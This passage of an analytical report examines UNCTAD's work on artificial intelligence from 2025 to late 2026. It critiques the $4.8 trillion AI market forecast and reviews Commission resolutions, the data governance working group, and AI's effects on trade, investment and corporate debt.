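- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, from 2022 to 2024
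- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, from 2022
- the G7's statement on its "Hiroshima process" for advanced AI, from 2023
- the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, from 2023
- the ministerial statement of the AI summit in Seoul, from 2024

None of these is a UN instrument, and several come from organizations that most countries cannot simply join, so the number partly reflects membership in those organizations. The report also describes the recommendation on AI ethics that the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted in 2021, and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. Many of the 118 countries took part in those. The 118 were absent from the initiatives through which rich countries set their own rules, including the first binding treaty on AI. This is a valid complaint, but narrower than the one in the press release.

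### The $4.8 trillion forecast

UNCTAD estimated that the AI market was worth $189 billion in 2023 and would reach $4.8 trillion by 2033, which implies growth of about 38 per cent a year.

Both figures are based on the work of Facts and Factors, a commercial market-research firm whose forecast ends in 2030. According to an annex, UNCTAD used 2023 and 2033 as common dates for all 17 technologies and applied each firm's growth rate to the whole period. At 38 per cent a year, the AI market would be worth about $1.8 trillion in 2030. The other $3 trillion, more than 60 per cent of the 2033 figure, comes from the three years that UNCTAD added.

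Other firms disagree even about the market's starting size. Fortune Business Insights' *Artificial Intelligence Market Size to Surpass USD 2,025.12 billion by 2030* (2023) put the 2023 market at $515 billion, growing by 21.6 per cent a year. ABI Research (2024), which counted only AI software, estimated $35 billion. With its own starting figure of $189 billion and Fortune Business Insights' growth rate, UNCTAD would have forecast about $1.3 trillion for 2033. A reader can reasonably conclude little more from these figures than that market research firms expected AI to grow very fast.

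The press release compared the $4.8 trillion to the size of Germany's economy, and UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025) repeated the comparison. But the $4.8 trillion measures sales, while gross domestic product (GDP) counts only the value each firm adds to the inputs it buys. Sales can count the same value several times, for example when a chipmaker sells to a cloud company, which sells computing to an AI developer, which sells a service to a bank. The comparison also sets the AI market of 2033 against today's German economy. UNCTAD acknowledged a similar problem in a footnote to the report, which says that comparing the market value of technology companies with Africa's GDP mixes a stock with a flow.

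The 2021 and 2025 forecasts show how UNCTAD's picture of AI had changed. The growth rates and shares here follow from its published totals.

| | 2021 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies covered | 11 | 17 |
| AI market at the start | $16 billion (2017) | $189 billion (2023) |
| AI market at the end | $191 billion (2024) | $4.8 trillion (2033) |
| Growth of AI per year | 43% | 38% |
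| Growth of the other technologies per year | 37% | 18% |
| AI's share of the total at the end | 6% | about 30% |
| Internet of Things' share at the end | 46% | 19% |

The $189 billion for 2023 is almost exactly what the 2021 report had expected for 2024. The match could easily be luck, because the two figures come from different sources that may define AI differently, and estimates for 2023 range from $35 billion to $515 billion.

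AI went from a mid-sized item on the list to the largest, even though UNCTAD expected it to grow slightly more slowly than before. In 2021 the staff had picked the most optimistic growth rates available, so they expected nearly every technology on the list to grow rapidly. By 2025 the expected growth of the other technologies had halved, and AI had ten years to outgrow them. AI's new share therefore reflects lower expectations for the other technologies as much as enthusiasm for AI.

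### Proposals

UNCTAD's most developed proposal would make AI companies report publicly on what their systems do. The model is environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, in which companies publish information on matters such as emissions and working conditions. Under the AI version, a company would:

1. assess the effects of a system on jobs, human rights, safety and the environment, before and after releasing it
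2. publish how the system reaches decisions and how the company collects and uses data
3. submit these reports to auditors, who could certify that the system meets agreed standards

Reporting would be voluntary at first and become mandatory once the standards had settled. Many stock exchanges already require listed companies to publish ESG reports or explain why they haven't, and UNCTAD suggested similar oversight for AI, backed by fines or limits on deployment. UNCTAD repeated the idea that June in a policy brief, *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* (2025).

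UNCTAD's plan did not specify who would write the standards or impose the fines, though it listed forums where governments could discuss common requirements, including the Commission on Science and Technology for Development. A stock exchange cannot impose rules on unlisted companies, and OpenAI was unlisted when the report came out. UNCTAD argued that large companies have little need to accommodate small countries, which suggests that a small country acting alone could not enforce the rules. Disclosure would also do little to reduce concentration, since a company can report fully on its models and still own most of the computing power.

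To address access more directly, UNCTAD also wanted governments to link the world's scattered open-source models and open data so that poorer countries could adapt them. It proposed a centre, modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, to give developing countries technical help with AI. It also proposed more cooperation among developing countries, for instance through AI provisions in their trade agreements.

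The most ambitious idea was a shared computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory where researchers from many countries share particle accelerators. An AI facility would be easier to spread over several sites than an accelerator, and researchers who cannot afford their own hardware could use it. But UNCTAD did not estimate the cost or say who would pay, and public spending on AI was small compared with industry's. By UNCTAD's own figures, industry spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside the Department of Defense spent $1.5 billion and the European Commission $1.1 billion.

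## April 2025 to December 2026: AI in UNCTAD's mandates and economic reports

UNCTAD's staff wrote the 2025 report on AI, which did not commit governments to anything. Over the next twenty months, member states addressed AI in their own texts, mostly in general terms. Meanwhile, UNCTAD's economists began to treat AI as a force in the world economy because spending on chips and servers had become large enough to affect the figures for trade, investment and debt.

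### The Geneva Consensus

In October 2025 UNCTAD held its sixteenth ministerial conference in Geneva, where member states adopted the Geneva Consensus, the text that guides its work until the next conference. In it, they called for stronger international cooperation on science and technology and "concrete capacity-building support for developing countries", according to *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session*, an UNCTAD speech from April 2026. This wording allows almost any work UNCTAD might do on AI, from advising on national strategies to training programmers, but does not require UNCTAD to do that work.

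The speaker was Pedro Manuel Moreno, UNCTAD's deputy head and by then its acting Secretary-General, a role he still held in December 2026. Moreno said "195 countries" had adopted the text. UNCTAD has 195 members, but *Shaping the Future* (2026), its annual report for 2025, records 171 countries at the conference, so Moreno apparently included states that did not attend.

Officials also kept using the staff's numbers. eTrade for all, an e-commerce partnership that UNCTAD leads, reported on two ministerial round tables about AI and the digital economy, at which Rebeca Grynspan said that "AI's trajectory isn't predetermined". The partnership repeated the forecast of a market worth nearly $5 trillion and the count of 118 countries missing from discussions of AI governance. Moreno repeated the forecast in April 2026 but compared the market with Japan's economy, rather than with Germany's as in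 the press release. Both comparisons have the same flaw. UNCTAD has published the *Technology and Innovation Report*, the source of the forecast, every two years since 2021, so the next edition would be due in 2027.

Budget cuts left UNCTAD with fewer people to carry out its new mandate. It abolished 73 posts from January 2026, equal to about a tenth of its staff.

### The Commission's session on AI

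The Commission on Science and Technology for Development, for which UNCTAD serves as secretariat, met from 20 to 24 April 2026 on the priority theme "Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence". *Report of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development*, by the session's chair, Zhang (2026), records participants from 95 countries and describes their concern that AI could deepen divides between and within countries.

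UNCTAD's staff introduced a report on the theme, submitted to the Commission in the UN Secretary-General's name. A panel followed, and one of its speakers, Kenny Shui, came from Our Hong Kong Foundation, a think tank that had contributed heavily to UNCTAD's 2025 report. Delegates therefore heard partly from people who already shared UNCTAD's views.

The Commission then adopted two draft resolutions and sent them to the Economic and Social Council for approval. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026) contains both texts. In the preamble to the resolution on science, technology and innovation, states welcomed the Commission's work on its theme, called for "ethical, safe and inclusive" AI and acknowledged AI's growing effect on the environment. The resolution also makes 24 recommendations to governments, on subjects such as broadband,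 science teaching and support for start-ups, but none of them mentions AI. The recommendations to UNCTAD do not mention it either. States encouraged UNCTAD to seek funding for its reviews of national science policies, to promote a technology bank for the least developed countries and to strengthen its support for the Commission.

The other resolution follows up the World Summit on the Information Society and contains more on AI. States encouraged international partnerships that would give developing countries access to open AI models, open training data and computing power. They also recognized that sharing digital gains fairly depends on "efforts to tackle concentrations of technological capacity and market power". UNCTAD's staff had argued this since 2019, and governments accepted it by consensus in this resolution.

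UNCTAD's staff deserve only limited credit for the resolution. Most of it recalls or repeats what states had agreed elsewhere in the UN, so the sentence on market power may owe nothing to UNCTAD's reports. The passage on access overlaps with UNCTAD's 2025 proposals for shared computing and open models, but states committed no money to it and left out UNCTAD's plan for public reporting by AI companies. In 2027, a task force led by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, is due to recommend ways of financing digital development.

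### The positions that states recorded

Few of the recorded objections concerned AI. Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador dissociated themselves from a paragraph on the gender digital divide. Paraguay also recorded its position on paragraphs 55 and 74, which the Commission described as relating to the 2030 Agenda, the UN plan that contains the Sustainable Development Goals. In the printed text, however, paragraph 55 is about AI governance. The numbering may have shifted during drafting, in which case Paraguay was not objecting to AI governance.

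The United States made a "general statement", but the Commission's record does not include what the country said, so it is unclear from the record whether it objected to the language on AI or market power.

In its reservation, Brazil's delegate objected to the qualifiers "voluntary" and "mutually agreed" on technology transfer. Under those terms, the owner of a technology decides whether to share it and at what price. The negotiators of UNCTAD's failed code of conduct had fought over the terms of technology transfer in the 1970s and 1980s, when the technology was mostly industrial. Applied to AI, the qualifiers would let a company refuse to supply its models or chips to a poor country, regardless of the resolution's provisions on access.

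### The working group on data governance

The Commission's most concrete new task is to set up a working group on data governance. The UN General Assembly requested the group in paragraph 48 of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI adopted in September 2024. The group will hold a dialogue on data governance "at all levels as relevant for development". It may also recommend "equitable and interoperable" arrangements, meaning ones that share the gains fairly and let different countries' rules work together. Non-governmental participants can also join. Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, a vice-chair of the Commission, chairs the group.

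The group has organized its work into four tracks:

- principles of data governance
- interoperability
- equitable sharing of benefits
- data flows

The last two are the hardest to reconcile. A government that wants a share of the profits from its citizens' data has a reason to restrict exports of those data until it gets one, while a company that works in many countries wants the data to move freely. States left this conflict unresolved in their April resolution. They highlighted "data free flow with trust" but added that it must respect "applicable legal frameworks", which a government with strict export rules can read as permission to keep them.

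In July 2026 Zhang told the Economic and Social Council that the group was still preparing its progress report. The Commission will consider the report in April 2027 and then send it to the General Assembly. This schedule would just meet the deadline, because the Assembly's eighty-first session ends that September.

In its 2021 report, UNCTAD argued for global rules on data, and the group's four tracks fit that argument well. In the April resolution, states recognized UNCTAD's "efforts to support the establishment" of the group, according to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. They were crediting UNCTAD with helping to set up the group, which a secretariat does once the General Assembly has made a decision, so the resolution isn't evidence that the 2021 report led to that decision.

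UNCTAD had asked for a global framework with a new international body, but governments gave it only a discussion group inside a commission it already served. From the evidence, I think UNCTAD helped to keep the subject under discussion and the Compact's negotiators chose the least demanding version of the idea available.

The Commission has since chosen data as the priority theme for its session of 19 to 23 April 2027, under the title "Data governance for development: from asymmetry to equitable stewardship". After one year on AI, it is returning to data, the subject through which UNCTAD first approached AI.

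### The UN dialogue on AI governance

UNCTAD seems to have had a minor part in the UN's main new forum on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first dialogue to follow in July 2026. The dialogue's two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, came to the Commission in April 2026 to brief delegates and hear their views. The head of the International Telecommunication Union, co-coordinator of the dialogue's joint secretariat, also spoke.

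UNCTAD had more influence over coordination. In 2026 it chaired the United Nations Group on the Information Society, through which UN agencies align their digital work. The group had drafted a road map for fitting the Compact's commitments into the older arrangements of the World Summit. Delegates welcomed the draft but asked for detailed timelines, clear responsibilities and measurable targets.

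### AI in the trade figures

UNCTAD's economists approached AI differently from their colleagues, who in 2018 had presented new technology mainly as a tool for development. By 2026, AI affected what a country could export and whether foreign companies would invest there, even if nobody in the country used it.

The main text for this period is UNCTAD's 2026 *Trade and Development Report*, part of an annual series that began in 1981. UNCTAD released the report on 9 October 2026 and presented it in Beijing on 30 November. A Chinese news item that originated with the state broadcaster CCTV, 每经网's *联合国贸发会议：中国是世界经济增长的稳定器* (2026), calls China a stabilizer of world growth in its headline. It reports that exports of AI-related products grew by 22 per cent in 2025 and accounted for 42 per cent of the growth in goods trade.

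These figures are better than the $4.8 trillion forecast because they describe goods that companies had already sold. They also allow a rough estimate of the AI trade's size. UNCTAD estimated that goods trade grew by 4.7 per cent in 2025, so AI-related products would have contributed about 2 percentage points. To contribute that much while growing at 22 per cent, they must have made up about 9 per cent of goods trade the year before. This share is approximate because the 4.7 per cent is adjusted for inflation and the 22 per cent may not be.

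The category is also loose, since UNCTAD's examples are semiconductors, servers and data-processing equipment, and many semiconductors end up in cars and phones. Trade statistics can count the same chip twice, when one country exports it and another exports the server that contains it. The 42 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how much of the growth came from AI, though I doubt a stricter definition would make the boom disappear.

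UNCTAD reported that servers and similar machines made up about three quarters of the growth in US imports in 2025. It also reported that trade in semiconductors grew by 25 per cent and trade in information and communication technology products by 14 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, while car trade grew more slowly than average.

UNCTAD was less successful at predicting how long the boom would last. Earlier in 2026 it expected growth in goods trade to fall to between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent that year, partly because it thought the boom would probably cool. By October it expected trade in goods and services together to grow by about 4 per cent after inflation. The second forecast is clearly more optimistic, although the two are not directly comparable.

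UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update (December 2026)* (2026) put world trade in 2026 at about $41 trillion, more than $5 trillion above 2025. This rise of roughly 15 per cent is nearly four times the inflation-adjusted growth UNCTAD had forecast, so most of it must come from higher prices. Global Issues' *Global trade reaches record $35 trillion despite conflicts* (2026) attributes the higher trade values to an energy shock caused by the war between the United States and Iran. Trade outside AI was weak. Das (2026), in *Agricultural and traditional manufacturing trade stagnates as AI fuels global trade boom*, reported stagnation in farm goods and traditional manufacturing, on which many poorer countries depend.

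The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026*, published on 1 December, reached a similar conclusion. It called goods that enable AI a major driver of trade and found that a handful of economies had most of the export gains. It was more hopeful than UNCTAD about policy, noting that many countries were signing or deepening trade agreements even as restrictions spread.

### Who earns the money

UNCTAD said the value from AI products is concentrated in China, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. It put Nvidia's share of value creation at 67 per cent, according to 程 (2026) in *2.6%！联合国贸发会议预测，2026年全球GDP增长将放缓*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

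The article does not define the total on which the 67 per cent is based. One chip designer is unlikely to create two thirds of all the value in AI, since that would leave a third for every other chipmaker, cloud company and AI developer in the world. The figure more likely comes from an exercise that *Yapay zekada kârın payı yüzde 70'e yaklaşırken emeğin payı yüzde 14'te kaldı!* (Karaca, 2026) described a week later. UN analysts had traced who earned the value added in making a single advanced AI server. After-tax profit made up 68 per cent and workers' pay 14.2 per cent.

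I could not confirm that the Nvidia figure comes from the same exercise. If it does, it describes one machine, presumably built around Nvidia's chips. It would still suggest that a country assembling such servers competes for a small part of their value, however many it exports.

Foreign direct investment, in which a company builds or buys a business abroad, rose by 6 per cent to $1.6 trillion in 2025 after two years of decline. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of the rise to a few very large projects, especially in digital infrastructure for AI. Investment grew by 11 per cent in developed economies and by 2 per cent in developing ones. These growth rates imply that about four fifths of the increase went to developed economies, although developing economies still received $901 billion, more than half of the total.

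"Strategic sectors" made up 44 per cent of the value of greenfield projects, which a foreign company builds from scratch, compared with 16 per cent in 2020. The comparison somewhat exaggerates AI's role, because UNCTAD's term also covers clean energy and semiconductors, and because 2020, the first year of the pandemic, is an unusual baseline.

Global Issues quotes Anastasia Nesvetailova, who directs UNCTAD's work on macroeconomics, as saying that only "a fraction" of companies' investment now follows traditional concerns such as low labour costs, and that value is moving into sectors "where the barriers to entry are high and rising". Some of these barriers are technical, but UNCTAD also blamed government export controls and screening of foreign investment.

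This nearly reverses what UNCTAD's economists argued in 2017, which was that low wages still left poor countries the usual route into industry. They may have been right about robots, because low wages can keep a clothing factory from automating, but low wages may not help a country attract a data centre.

### Debt and financial risk

UNCTAD's newest concern about AI is a financial crash. 程 reported that UNCTAD expects debt to reach $4.1 trillion by 2030, against total capital spending of $5.5 trillion. If both figures refer to the same AI projects, companies would be borrowing about three quarters of what they spend. In 2021, UNCTAD wrote that the big platforms had expanded partly by spending their own profits.

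The danger UNCTAD described starts in the corporate bond market, where technology companies raise much of the money. If lending slows, some of those bonds lose value, and the losses can spread to their holders. Circular funding makes the problem harder to see. A large technology company may invest in an AI laboratory that then spends the money on the company's own chips or cloud services, so sales look healthy even if there are few outside customers. Profits also depend on advanced chips, memory and chipmaking equipment shipped along disputed routes, and new export controls could raise costs or cut off supplies.

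Like any projection to 2030, the totals could be very wrong. Companies can stop building if revenue falls short, but they would find it harder to get out of debts they have already taken on. A crash could also hurt countries that gained little from the boom, for example if investors pulled their money out of riskier economies.

UNCTAD advised developing countries to coordinate their industrial, financial and technology policies, connect foreign investors with local suppliers and keep more of the value at home. This is sensible advice for getting a larger share of the boom, but it offers much less protection if the boom ends. A country that followed it by building an industry around AI hardware would have more to lose.
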